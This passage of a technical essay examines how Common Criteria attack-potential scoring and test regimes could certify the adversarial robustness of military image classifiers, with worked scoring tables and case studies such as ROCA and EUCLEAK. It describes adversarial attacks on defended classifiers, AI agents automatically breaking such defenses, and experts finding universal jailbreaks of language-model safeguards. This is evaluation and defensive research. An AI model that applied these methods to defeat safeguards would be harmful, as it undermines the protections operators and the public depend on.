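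At the other extreme, ENISA gives no points for repeating an attack that has already exposed a master key shared by every card. Trained models come close to this case because copies of a delivered classifier normally have the same parameters. A printed pattern that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, so repeating the attack may require little more than a printer.

The smartcard document also partly addresses vendors' fears of open-ended testing. ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, and evaluators have to justify any departure from this to the certification body. The vendor can challenge the scores before certification, and if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides.

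### An attack on a defended classifier

Suppose the vehicle classifier has a defense that masks its gradients, and the vendor claims in the Security Target that the classifier keeps 60% accuracy against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel. An expert obtains a design document that the vendor shares with its partners under a non-disclosure agreement. The expert also has access to a captured drone for a few hours and copies its software. After two weeks of work on an ordinary computer, the expert has an attack that cuts accuracy to 30% within the 8-step limit, which disproves the claim.

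The table gives scores for this attack and some variations on it, all with the same model, budget and drop in accuracy.

| Circumstances | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted design document | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 | Enhanced-basic |
| Vendor has published the design | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | Basic |
| Design is a critical secret | 2 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 20 | High |
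| Expert spends a month working out the design from the copied software | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | Enhanced-basic |
| Someone has published the attack script | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Basic |

If the attack requires the restricted document, the product can pass AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2. It could pass AVA_VAN.4 if the design were a critical secret and no other attack took less effort. Once the attack script is public, the product fails every grade.

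On the smartcard scale, finding the original attack would score 3 for time, 5 for expertise, 2 for knowledge and 1 for standard equipment, a total of 11. Repeating it in under a day with a proficient person and standard equipment would score 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment, a total of 7. The sum of 18 would count as resistance to a basic attacker. If the script ran in under an hour, repeating the attack would score 4 and the sum would fall to 15, which earns no rating. These bands suit chips and should not be used to judge classifiers, but a buyer could see from the separate figures that most of the protection disappears once others have the script.

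### Points for secrecy

Critical secrecy adds 11 points, more than three months of an attacker's time would add. In the table above, it raises the total from 9 to 20 without any change to the model. Researchers who design adaptive attacks assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, so they would always use the second row. Even ordinary confidentiality adds 3 points, enough to move the model from failing every grade to passing two.

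There is a case for counting secrecy toward the effort an attack needs, because an enemy who has to steal a document needs more resources than one who can download it. According to ENISA, a vendor's claim that information is sensitive or critical requires an audit of the sites where the vendor keeps it. A military buyer that controls who sees the design may get protection from secrecy for a while.

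But the protection fails if an enemy can capture a copy and work out the design from the software. The easiest route then scores 11, as the fourth row shows, however carefully the vendor guards the documents. The critical secret adds nothing to the score, because the evaluator has to go by the easiest route. IPA describes the same choice for ordinary software, where an expert can either obtain secret information and develop an attack quickly, or take longer and reverse-engineer the product. Sometimes the attacker does not need a copy. Yamaguchi (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, notes that attackers can train a substitute model on similar data, and that pictures which fool the substitute typically fool the original too.

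A vendor could make copying harder by encrypting the software and locking it inside a protected chip. If extracting it took specialised equipment and a hardware expert as well as a machine-learning expert, the original attack would score 2 + 8 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18, which is moderate. The extra points reflect real work for the attacker, but they measure the chip's protection rather than the model's, and they would no longer apply if a substitute model worked just as well.

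The smartcard scale can also work with the researchers' assumption. The *Threat Model* of OpenPRoT, an open-source hardware security project, bases its attacker profile on that scale, treats the design as public and classes only the signing keys as critical. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to depend on this sort of secret, since its owner can replace it. A buyer of a classifier could follow the same rule, or ask the evaluator for two totals, one with the points for secrecy and one without.

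### What the evaluator knows and what an attacker must find out

The evaluator starts with the design evidence and a working copy, which an attacker does not have. ENISA states that the score must still reflect how hard the attack would be for people outside the laboratory, and that sharing information with an authorised laboratory does not lower that information's secrecy rating.

An evaluator who reads the source code might find a weakness in an afternoon and break the classifier the next morning. Recording one day and no special knowledge of the classifier would give a total of 6 or 7, which is too low if an attacker would first need to steal the code. The total would be too high if the evaluator added 11 points for using critical source code when an attacker with no documents could have broken the classifier by adapting a published attack.

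The evaluator therefore has to find as many weaknesses as possible using all the evidence, and work out the least effort that someone starting with nothing would need to exploit each one. The evaluator can only estimate that effort, because they cannot forget the documents. A separate team that attacked the product without the documents would give a better estimate, but would cost more.

### Published attacks and AI tools

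In the last row of the table, a script lowers the score from 12 to 4. Machine-learning researchers often publish their attack code, so this can happen soon after someone finds an attack. One attack may also work on many products, as with the detection defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The next vendor to sell such a detector would get few points for inventing the attack.

When evaluators can reuse a new type of attack on other products, the time and expertise spent inventing it earn points under ENISA's rule only until a date that the certification body sets. A scheme for machine learning would need a similar rule and someone to keep track of which attacks had become established.

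AI systems also lower scores by standing in for expertise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that in late 2023 AI models could rarely complete hacking tasks suited to an apprentice. By 2025, the best completed half of them on average, and one model became the first to complete any tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. The length of hacking tasks that models could finish was doubling about every eight months. These results cover models released up to October 2025, and later models are more capable.

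They do not show that an AI tool can break a defended classifier. The automated agent that Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested in 2025 broke only 13% of a set of real defenses, although newer models may do better. If a proficient person with such a tool could do in one day what took the expert two weeks, the first attack in the table would score 7 (0 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0) instead of 12, and the product would fail every grade.

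The evaluator would also have to decide what kind of equipment the tool is. A service that anyone can subscribe to is standard equipment. A model that its maker supplies only to selected customers fits the description of bespoke equipment because its distribution is controlled, and it would add 7 points. The total would be 14, so the expert working without the tool would still score lower, at 12. Which route scores lower could change as soon as the maker opened the model to everyone. IPA already tells evaluators to calculate scores from current information, even when they have evaluated a similar product before.

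### Effort and the size of the change

A perturbation budget limits how far the attacker may alter the image, while attack potential measures how hard it is to find an alteration that works. The two attacks on the rounding defense had the same budget, but the successful one took slightly more thought. Conversely, throwing a tarpaulin over a tank takes almost no skill or effort but changes nearly every pixel of the vehicle.

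The requirement drafted earlier for the vehicle classifier contains both numbers because neither can replace the other. A vendor who reports only 60% accuracy at 8 steps leaves out how hard the evaluator tried, while reporting only resistance to a moderate attacker leaves out what that attacker may do to the picture.

Computing power has little effect on an attack's Common Criteria score. The attack on the k-winners-take-all defense used about two million network evaluations per picture. A computer that evaluates 10,000 small pictures a second would need 200 seconds per picture, or about 17 hours for 300 pictures, which still scores 0 for time once the attacker has the code. ENISA rates equipment mainly by purchase price: up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. It counts online services as equipment and lets evaluators reconsider a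 bespoke rating if attackers can rent the equipment. Doubling the computation that an attack needs would therefore rarely change its score.

### Risk scores proposed for machine learning

Yamaguchi proposes another way to combine effort with success, using an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. The analyst calculates a probability for each attack method by multiplying its measured error rate on the model by a weight between 0 and 1 for how easy it is to use. A method that comes with a standard software library has a higher weight than one that exists only as experimental code. For each scenario, the analyst multiplies the probability of the best method by the chance that the attacker can complete the ordinary steps, such as placing a sticker on a road sign.

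Multiplying the success rate by the weight hides a difference that matters to a buyer. A method that fools the model 90% of the time with a weight of 0.3 scores 0.27, and so does one that fools it 30% of the time with a weight of 0.9. If someone packages the first method into an easy tool, its score could triple. Yamaguchi's tree also gives the minimum number of queries needed by an attacker who can only submit inputs, which a designer can use to set a query limit for each user.

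Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, give each type of attack a risk score from 0 to 10. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about the system and one particular attacker. For each type of attack, the method multiplies together values for the conditions it needs, such as the ability to alter training data, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. It then multiplies this by the success rate in published papers on similar systems, which gives the likelihood $L$. The likelihoods for digital and physical versions of the attack are combined with the damage $I$:

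$$S = 10 \times \big[1-(1-L_{\text{digital}})(1-L_{\text{physical}})\big] \times I,$$

with a maximum of 10. If $L$ is 0.6 for the digital version and 0.2 for the physical one, the bracket equals 0.68, and damage of 0.5 gives a risk of 3.4. The paper's formula for $I$ appears to contain a slip, because as printed it falls when the damage gets worse, although the text describes the opposite.

A high score in FRAME means more danger, whereas a high attack potential means a more difficult attack. The more important difference is where the numbers come from. FRAME assigns feasibility values relative to the other attacks on the list, with 1 for the easiest and 0 for the hardest, so a score of 3 for one system is not equivalent to a 3 for another. The success rates come from other people's experiments. A language model extracted them from papers, with an average accuracy of 0.8 on the 50 records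 that the researchers checked by hand. These rates do not depend on how well a new defense works. The method may help a buyer decide which kinds of attack a claim should cover, but it cannot replace an attack on the delivered product.

### Expert hours

The most direct measure of effort is how long skilled people take to succeed. The AI Security Institute uses this measure to test the safeguards that stop language models from answering harmful requests. Its testers look for a universal attack, one that works across a range of forbidden requests. They compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards on one and more than 7 hours on the other, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the second.

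The institute has found a universal attack on every system it has tested, so a simple pass or fail would not distinguish between them. The Common Criteria table would separate them only slightly. The attacks that took 10 minutes and 7 hours would both count as less than a day and score 0 for time. The first relied on a publicly known weakness, so a proficient person might have managed it, which scores 3 points, while the second needed an expert, which scores 6. Unless secrecy or access added points, both models would fail all five grades. The smartcard scale has a separate level for attacks that take less than an hour, but the difference in time would add only 1 point to the score for finding the attack.

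The researchers' assumptions also leave only expertise and time to add to the Common Criteria score. If the design is public and the attacker has a copy of the system and an ordinary computer, knowledge, access and equipment all score 0. One expert scores 6, and the remaining points must come from the time the attack takes.

| Grade | Points needed | Time the cheapest attack must take one expert |
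|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | 10 | More than two weeks |
| AVA_VAN.3 | 14 | More than two months |
| AVA_VAN.4 | 20 | More than four months |
| AVA_VAN.5 | 25 | More than six months |

These figures are demanding for software that an attacker can study in private, and they are hard to confirm. ENISA notes that in practice an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, so a total that depends on four or six months of work has to be extrapolated. Its smartcard rules allow extra points for attacks longer than four months only if measurements show how the time grows, for example when each additional bit of a secret takes a known number of hours. No comparable rule exists for the time a person needs to think of a new attack on a classifier.

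Hours also have weaknesses as a measure. The result depends on who the experts are, what they have attacked before and whether they get lucky, and the institute's comparison covers only two models. Hours leave out work that other people have already done, so the figure can drop suddenly when someone publishes a method, as a points total can. Each figure also applies to only one kind of failure, and the institute found that the same model took much less time to defeat on requests unrelated to biological misuse. A buyer who wanted to use hours would have to specify the testers' experience, the documents they receive and the result that ends the count.

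## Prescribed tests and attacks of the evaluator's own design

One expert team may take much longer than another to break the same classifier, or may never succeed. The fourth premise is that evaluators can still make attacks of their own design repeatable and comparable, so that a verdict does not depend on which laboratory the vendor hired. Common Criteria practitioners have long disagreed about this, and the 2022 edition of the standard accommodates both views.

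### Two approaches in the 2022 standard

In a 2022 guide to the new edition, ISO/IEC describes a specification-based and an attack-based approach. Under the specification-based approach, a community of experts writes a Protection Profile that fixes both the requirements and the tests. The evaluator works through these and does no product-specific penetration testing. Under the attack-based approach, the evaluator applies the flaw hypothesis method up to the attack potential that the claimed AVA_VAN grade covers.

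| | Specification-based | Attack-based |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the tests | A technical community, before any evaluation | The evaluator, for the product at hand |
| What the vendor knows beforehand | Every test | The grade and the general method |
| Conformance to a Protection Profile | Exact | Usually strict or demonstrable |
| Assurance levels | Often none | EALs and AVA_VAN grades |
| An attack discovered after the profile appeared | Untested until the community revises the profile | The evaluator has to consider it |
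| What keeps laboratories alike | Detailed steps and fixed pass criteria | The common methodology and the scheme's supervision |

ISO/IEC acknowledges that fixed tests leave out attacks the profile's authors did not consider, and that vendors cannot anticipate everything evaluators will try when they design their own attacks. It recommends fixed tests to buyers who mainly want to confirm that a product passes a known list of tests, and evaluator-designed attacks to buyers who want evaluators to keep up with new attacks.

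The tests in a profile can be very concrete. The Application Software iTC, the international technical community that writes them for ordinary programs, has the evaluator run a program twice and confirm that it occupies different memory addresses each time, which makes some attacks harder. The product fails if the evaluator cannot successfully complete even one prescribed activity, apart from rare exceptions that the certification body has to agree to. A vendor can run these tests itself before paying a laboratory.

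Another test from the same community shows a possible drawback of this clarity. Many programs get the random numbers they need for encryption from the operating system. The evaluator decompiles such a program into readable code and searches it for the name of an approved function. The community says it does not expect evaluators to check whether the program uses the function correctly. A program that called the function and threw away the result would pass this test, though an evaluator free to design their own attacks would investigate it.

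### Why the United States moved to fixed tests

The NSA manages the US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), whose validators give technical guidance to the approved laboratories and check their results. For years NIAP accepted products with an EAL claim, and the vendor decided in the Security Target what the claim covered. *EAL Certification is Dead*, an account by the security vendor Forum Systems, describes how companies drew a narrow boundary around the evaluated product to finish evaluation faster, then advertised the high level without mentioning the boundary. According to the account, this damaged the credibility of both NIAP and the Common Criteria.

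Well before the scheme changed, its users had asked for something different. A review of NIAP presented at the computer security conference ACSAC (2005) found that stakeholders had many expectations, some of them conflicting. One was that conformance with a trusted Protection Profile should be compulsory. Another was that evaluators should review source code at every level, which would have made evaluations deeper and more expensive.

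NIAP adopted compulsory profiles. The change is visible in Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles*, where older entries from several countries carry levels such as EAL2 or EAL4, while an American profile of May 2012 has "None" in the assurance-level column. According to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, another vendor's page, NIAP stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations in 2013 and required exact conformance to a profile for the type of technology. According to NIAP (2023), military and government agencies, vendors, academics and laboratories develop the requirements and tests together and keep the profiles up to date.

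The laboratories themselves disagreed about prescribed tests. In *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a post on the testing company atsec's blog, the writer suspected some national authorities of trying to program evaluators with very specific profiles when they should have been raising the standard of their laboratories. After thirty years in IT security, the writer was sure that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". Five months later, atsec (2013) argued on the same blog that it made little sense to hold evaluators to a "vague" calculation of attack potential when profile writers could specify activities to suit the technology. Vendors would then know what customers needed, atsec argued, and laboratories could give more objective results.

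Both posts have a point, because NIAP's reform took the choice of scope away from the vendor and the choice of tests away from the evaluator. The complaint about narrow boundaries justifies only the change of scope. NIAP went further on scope in its February 2025 revision of the rules for accepting products. As atsec explains, a profile must now include the product's core functionality, which NIAP defines as the primary purpose for which the vendor markets it. Under such a rule, a company selling an image classifier as "robust" could not have only the product's login screen evaluated.

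A military buyer could adopt this half of the reform and still let the evaluator choose the attacks. ISO/IEC notes that the attack-based approach does not rule out exact conformance. The buyer would write the profile, including the permitted changes to a picture and the required accuracy, and every vendor would have to accept it unaltered.

### Why smartcard evaluation kept free attack

European smartcard evaluators still work this way. ENISA's scoring rules are written for an evaluator who looks for the easiest attack on a particular chip. A bank card is out of its issuer's control once a customer has it, criminals can profit from breaking it, and a flaw in one design affects every copy. A list of tests that chip makers had known for years would be a poor guide to what criminals will try next.

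Attacks of the evaluator's own design are also easier to supervise for smartcards than for most products. The chips resemble one another, so an evaluator's experience with one carries over to the next, and a fairly small number of specialised laboratories do the evaluations. European certification bodies, laboratories and chip makers maintain a joint catalogue of attack methods, which they share among themselves but do not publish. Each laboratory is expected to know these methods and still has to work out how they apply to the chip it is testing.

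The American scheme covers many kinds of product, from firewalls to office software, and most of them change with every update. The three person-months that ENISA expects for a new chip would be hard to pay for on every version, and the vendor might replace a version before the work on it finished. Fixed tests are quick because nobody has to devise a test plan for the product. They also let a buyer compare two firewalls, since both went through the same steps. ISO/IEC gives this kind of comparison as one of the purposes of exact conformance.

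### Fixed attack suites in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have built their own prescribed test, AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run one after another. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic checks that the search has finished, and the variety of its attacks. Two of the attacks are versions of a gradient search called Auto-PGD, the third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) quotes AutoAttack's designers, who call the suite "parameter-free, computationally affordable, and user-independent". The specification-based approach likewise aims for a result that does not depend on who runs the test.

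RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which has made it much harder to publish a defense tested against only one weak attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, find that the rankings depend heavily on the perturbation budget. When they moved away from the budget that RobustBench uses, 17 defenses for small photographs shifted by at least five places when the budget limited the Euclidean size of the change. On a set of larger photographs, all ten models shifted by at least two places when the budget limited the largest change to any pixel. A vendor allowed to choose the budget could therefore influence its own rank.

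Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack gives the tester no way to tell a strong defense from a weak attack. The suite's settings are fixed, so a tester with more computing power cannot use it to get a better answer. Their alternative selects attacks from a large pool and divides a chosen number of queries among them, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They tried it on 13 defenses not used in the selection. When the limit was on the sum of all pixel changes, the selected attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of the 13 defenses with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. A contract could specify the number of queries to fix how hard the prescribed test searches.

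None of this makes a suite adaptive. In the 2020 comparison described earlier, the tailored attacks did better than the standard suite on two of four defenses. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defenses with tailored attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### How reliable the attack software is

A prescribed test is repeatable only if the laboratories run the same software. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. The study ran each implementation with default settings against nine models and allowed it 2,000 passes through the model per image.

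Their measure compares an attack with the best result that all the tested attacks achieved together. For each picture, they take the smallest successful change that any attack found. They then plot accuracy against the size of the permitted change, once for the single attack and once for the combination, and compare the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^{*}}.$$

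Here $\rho$ is the accuracy without an attack, $\epsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the combination brings accuracy to zero, $A$ is the area under the single attack's curve, and $A^{*}$ is the area under the combination's curve. In an invented example, a model starts at 90% accuracy and the combination brings it to zero at a budget of 10 steps, so $\rho\,\epsilon_0 = 9$. If the combination's area is 4 and the single attack's is 5, the optimality is $(9-5)/(9-4)$, or 80%. An attack that never succeeded within 10 steps would score zero.

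The same attack could score very differently depending on which implementation the tester used. With a budget on the sum of pixel changes, Auto-PGD reached 90.9% in its inventors' version and about 26% in a library called ART. The main difference Cinà and colleagues found in the code was that ART by default started the search from five random points instead of one, and so used up its passes before it had tried smaller changes. On the larger photographs, however, the inventors' version scored 36.2% and 39.1% under two other distance measures, where a different library's version scored 95.9% and 97%.

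Five implementations contained programming errors. One stopped with an error message whenever a picture's label had a certain value. Errors like that do little harm because the evaluator notices them. But a badly chosen default makes the defense look strong, and *Evaluating the Evaluators*, the 2025 summary of the same work, warns that people may then deploy models with a false sense of security.

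An implementation that scored low in this comparison may still be useful, since an evaluator who changed the settings or allowed more passes might do much better with it. The comparison also covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers. Still, two laboratories told to "run Auto-PGD" could both follow the instruction and reach opposite verdicts. A profile for machine-learning products would have to specify the library, its version and every setting. It would also need several attacks, since no single attack reached 100%.

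### Two laboratories and one defended classifier

Suppose two laboratories test the vehicle classifier described earlier, whose vendor claims at least 60% accuracy against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel by an attacker of moderate attack potential. Both use the same 300 pictures and the 65% pass mark. Laboratory A runs the standard suite and several attacks of its own, and the lowest accuracy it measures is 66%. At laboratory B, one expert spends three weeks attacking the defense and reduces accuracy to 31% within the same 8-step limit.

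*Under fixed tests*, the disagreement does not affect the verdict. If the profile prescribes the standard suite, both laboratories run it, get about 66% and report a pass. If their figures differed noticeably, the evaluation authority could compare the two set-ups step by step and find the mistake. Laboratory B's own attack is not on the list, so the product cannot fail because of it. The laboratory can describe the attack to the technical community, which may add it to the next version of the profile. The next vendor would then have to withstand it, but this vendor can still deliver a classifier that one expert can defeat in three weeks.

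*Under free attack*, laboratory B's result decides the matter. The authority can verify it without relying on either laboratory's reputation, by running the altered pictures through the delivered classifier, checking that no pixel has changed by more than 8 steps, and counting the wrong labels. Laboratory A correctly reported what its attacks achieved, but the vendor's claim is false.

The authority must still check how much effort the attack takes. Three weeks scores 4, an expert 6 and easy access to a copy 1, for a total of 11 if the attack needs no confidential information. The attack would have to score at least 20 for the product to resist a moderate attacker, so the product fails. The vendor could reply that laboratory B's expert relied on a design document that only a few of its staff may see. If the authority accepted that an outsider would need the document, the score would rise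 to 22 and the product would pass. The laboratories would then agree that the attack works but disagree about how much effort it takes.

Anyone can repeat an attack once an evaluator has found it, but a second evaluator might not have found it. The fourth premise therefore holds for failures but is doubtful for passes, which are the results buyers rely on.

In practice, usually only one of the two laboratories would evaluate a given product, and a vendor that was also the sponsor would choose laboratory A if it knew of both. Fixed tests remove most of the advantage of shopping around, because every laboratory follows the same steps. According to ISO/IEC, when evaluators design their own attacks, the evaluation schemes have to make sure that evaluators take similar approaches. The authority then has to judge whether a search that found nothing was a good one, which is harder than checking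 that a laboratory followed the steps.

A shared catalogue would help with that judgement. For machine learning, it could start with the techniques that broke the defenses in the 2018 and 2020 studies. Each entry would describe signs that a defense may be vulnerable to the attack and a way to check that the evaluator has run the attack properly. For each entry, Laboratory A would have to show that it had considered the attack or explain why it did not apply. Unlike with a list of fixed tests, the evaluator would be expected to adapt each entry and go beyond the catalogue.

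Keeping such a catalogue confidential, as the smartcard community does, would achieve little at first, because researchers have already published most of the methods. A defence ministry could add its own discoveries and share them only with the laboratories it uses. The authority could also occasionally give every laboratory the same classifier, with a hidden weakness that the authority knows about, and withdraw approval from laboratories that repeatedly miss such weaknesses.

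### Automating the tailored attack

Two laboratories might get the same result if they used the same software to design tailored attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) treats attack design as a search through known techniques. The program combines standard attacks, objectives for them to optimize, and changes that make the network easier to attack, such as removing a step that obstructs the attack. The choice of objective matters a good deal, since Tramèr and colleagues needed nine different ones for the thirteen defenses they evaluated. Laboratories that agreed on the list of techniques and the search procedure could expect similar results, but the search would miss any attack that is not a combination of techniques on the list.

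Language models can in principle write an attack that nobody listed. In AutoAdvExBench, the 2025 benchmark mentioned earlier, Carlini and colleagues gave language models 75 defenses to break without human help. Researchers' own code, often old and poorly documented, made up 51 of them, and the other 24 were tidy course exercises. For each defense, the agent could receive the paper, the code, a working version, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures. It had to return altered versions of the pictures, and it succeeded if the defense's accuracy fell below half its original value. A program can count the wrong labels, so the score did not depend on the agent's own account of its success.

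The agents worked through the four steps that a human attacker would take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best single model in the March 2025 version of the paper, and the table shows how many of the 51 real defenses it got through each step.

| Step | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense correctly on a picture | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient from it | 22 |
| Make a single-step attack work | 13 |
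| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The agent failed on twenty defenses before it could begin an attack, mostly because their code altered the input in complicated ways. Old software was also a serious obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of one programming library. When a defense masked its gradients so that the attack ran but made no progress, the agent never found the remedy. Research on adaptive attacks calls for the skill of finding that remedy.

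Carlini and colleagues report better results in the published version of July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Opus 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 did almost equally well on the exercises, at 79% and 75%, but Sonnet 3.5 broke only 13% of the real defenses. An authority that used textbook problems to test laboratories or their software could be misled about how well they break real defenses.

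Models have improved since, so these figures probably understate what a laboratory could do now. In *Claudini* (2026), two independent runs of an automated researcher against a language model's safeguards reached similar success rates, 75% and 80%, with very different methods. Agents did far worse without a library of earlier attacks. An acceptance test needs results that agree, even if the methods differ. The agents' dependence on a library is another argument for a shared catalogue of attacks, which both people and software could use.

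The variation between runs is harder to fix than the agents' lack of skill. The 30% and 37% figures in AutoAdvExBench imply that other agents or further runs broke some defenses that Opus 4 had not. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes holding constant an agent's instructions, its tools, the number of turns it may take and the setting that controls how random its answers are. Two laboratories could then expect much the same attack, but both would miss the same weaknesses, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the defense is sound. A vendor with the same agent could also rework its defense until the agent could no longer break it, which would make the automated attack one more test known beforehand.

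Running several agents, or one newer than any the vendor could have used, would make that harder and need not be too expensive. In the March 2025 tests, using the model cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, though research code is short and a delivered military system would take longer to test. The evaluator could then spend the weeks it is paid for on whatever the agents had failed to break.

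Agents also leave a better record than people do. The record a human evaluator produces for Common Criteria after a search depends on what the evaluator remembers to write down. Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* contains the agents' logs, arranged by defense and model. An evaluation authority could use such a log to see which ideas the agent tried, where it got stuck and whether it gave up too soon.

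Common Criteria laboratories are still finding out how far they can rely on AI tools. *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (ICCC, 2026) is the abstract of a talk scheduled for 30 September at the Common Criteria community's conference in Rome. It says the talk will report successes and failures from one laboratory's work, and it identifies the need for reproducibility as the main difficulty in deciding how far to rely on the tools.

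## What an unsuccessful search for attacks shows, and for how long

A buyer who accepts a classifier because an evaluator could not break it relies on the fifth premise, that a competent but unsuccessful search for attacks is evidence about the delivered product. National schemes have issued Common Criteria certificates based on evaluators' results since about 2000, and researchers have since broken some of the certified products.

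### What a pass asserts

A pass on vulnerability analysis means that an evaluator with the vendor's design evidence searched for a limited time and found no attack below the required grade of difficulty. The pass covers one version of the product in one configuration, and only while the assumptions in the Security Target hold. The evaluator may have found harder attacks and listed them as residual vulnerabilities, which do not prevent a pass.

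*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the rules of EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme. It defines an AVA_VAN level as indicating the "degree of cybersecurity evaluation activities" carried out to determine how well a product resists attack. The level therefore describes the evaluation work done and does not establish that no attack exists.

How much a pass should reassure the buyer depends on two probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability, before the evaluation, that an attack below the required grade exists, and let $c$ be the probability that the evaluator finds such an attack if there is one. After a pass, the probability that one exists is

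$$P(\text{attack exists} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c) + (1-q)}.$$

| Probability before the evaluation ($q$) | Evaluator finds 30% of such attacks | Evaluator finds 80% of such attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% |

The bottom row is probably more accurate for a new defense against adversarial examples. Other researchers have broken many published defenses, including all thirteen in the 2020 study, though that study did not choose its cases at random. If the bottom row is right, an attack would more likely than not exist even after a good evaluator passed the defense. An evaluator can calculate an upper limit on the success rate from failed trials, but this does not help because the limit applies only to the attacks the evaluator ran.

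Nobody publishes a figure for $c$ for chips or classifiers. The best available substitute is the record of certified products that later turned out to be weak.

### Three certified products

| Case | Certificate | Time before publication | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA: encryption keys from Infineon chips | EAL5+ for some devices, EAL4 for a chip used in PCs | At least five years, 2012 to 2017 | The method of choosing secret numbers made them partly predictable |
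| EUCLEAK: digital signatures from Infineon chips | Up to EAL6+ for one affected family | Possibly more than a decade, to 2024 | The time a calculation took depended on a secret |
| Windows 2000 | EAL4 | None, since the limits were public | The security claim assumed users who were not hostile |

#### ROCA

An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can recover the private key. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered that Infineon's chips generated primes by a fast method that gave them a recognisable structure. According to *ROCA*, a page by their research group, CRoCS, the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified to Common Criteria EAL5+ and under FIPS 140-2, a separate US standard for cryptographic products.

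Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gives the researchers' estimate that recovering a 2048-bit key took about 50 years on one processor, or a month on 600. Once the method was public, the attack scores 11 points on the general Common Criteria scale, with 4 for taking a month, 3 for needing a proficient person and 4 for needing specialised equipment. That is far below the 20 points an attack must need for a product to pass at EAL5.

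Before publication, the score would also have included the months of expert work needed to discover the method, and it might have been above 20. If so, the original pass was correct until the researchers published the method. The flaw may also have been outside what evaluators examine, because Common Criteria leaves weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms to the national schemes, and a method of choosing primes could count as part of the algorithm.

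#### EUCLEAK

The chips affected by EUCLEAK produce digital signatures with an algorithm called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number $k$ and calculates

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r x) \bmod n,$$

where $x$ is the private key, $h$ is derived from the message, $r$ and $s$ form the signature, and $n$ is a public constant. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can rearrange this and obtain $x = r^{-1}(s k - h) \bmod n$.

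*EUCLEAK*, a set of slides by Roche, who found the flaw, reports that the time Infineon's code took to calculate $k^{-1}$ depended on the number it was inverting. The chip first multiplied $k$ by a random 32-bit mask, so the timing revealed only the masked number. But a 32-bit mask has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can try them all.

Roche's chart of Common Criteria certificates for Infineon's chips covers 2009 to 2024, so the flaw may have survived many evaluations. Roche notes in earlier slides that one of the affected families, the SLE 78, supported certification up to EAL6+. EUCLEAK is a clearer failure than ROCA, because monitoring the time a calculation takes is one of the five generic kinds of attack that an evaluator must consider.

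heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security apparently had the flaw and had to be certified again, since they meet the criteria only with updated software.

#### Windows 2000

Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars on the evaluation of Windows 2000, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 achieves Common Criteria security certification* (2002). Soon afterwards, Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, criticised the result in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. He accepted that the product met its requirements but considered them inadequate. The Protection Profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and inadvertent or casual attempts at intrusion. Shapiro took this to mean that buyers should not connect the system to the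 Internet or run e-mail on it.

Shapiro also claimed that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. That goes too far, at least for the current standard, which gives the evaluator source code at EAL4. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blog post in reply, complains that people often overstate what an assurance level shows about a product's security. Both writers would agree that "EAL4" means little to a buyer who has not read the requirements behind it. A classifier's pass could likewise mislead a buyer who does not know that it was tested against changes of one step per pixel.

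#### A sound component used wrongly

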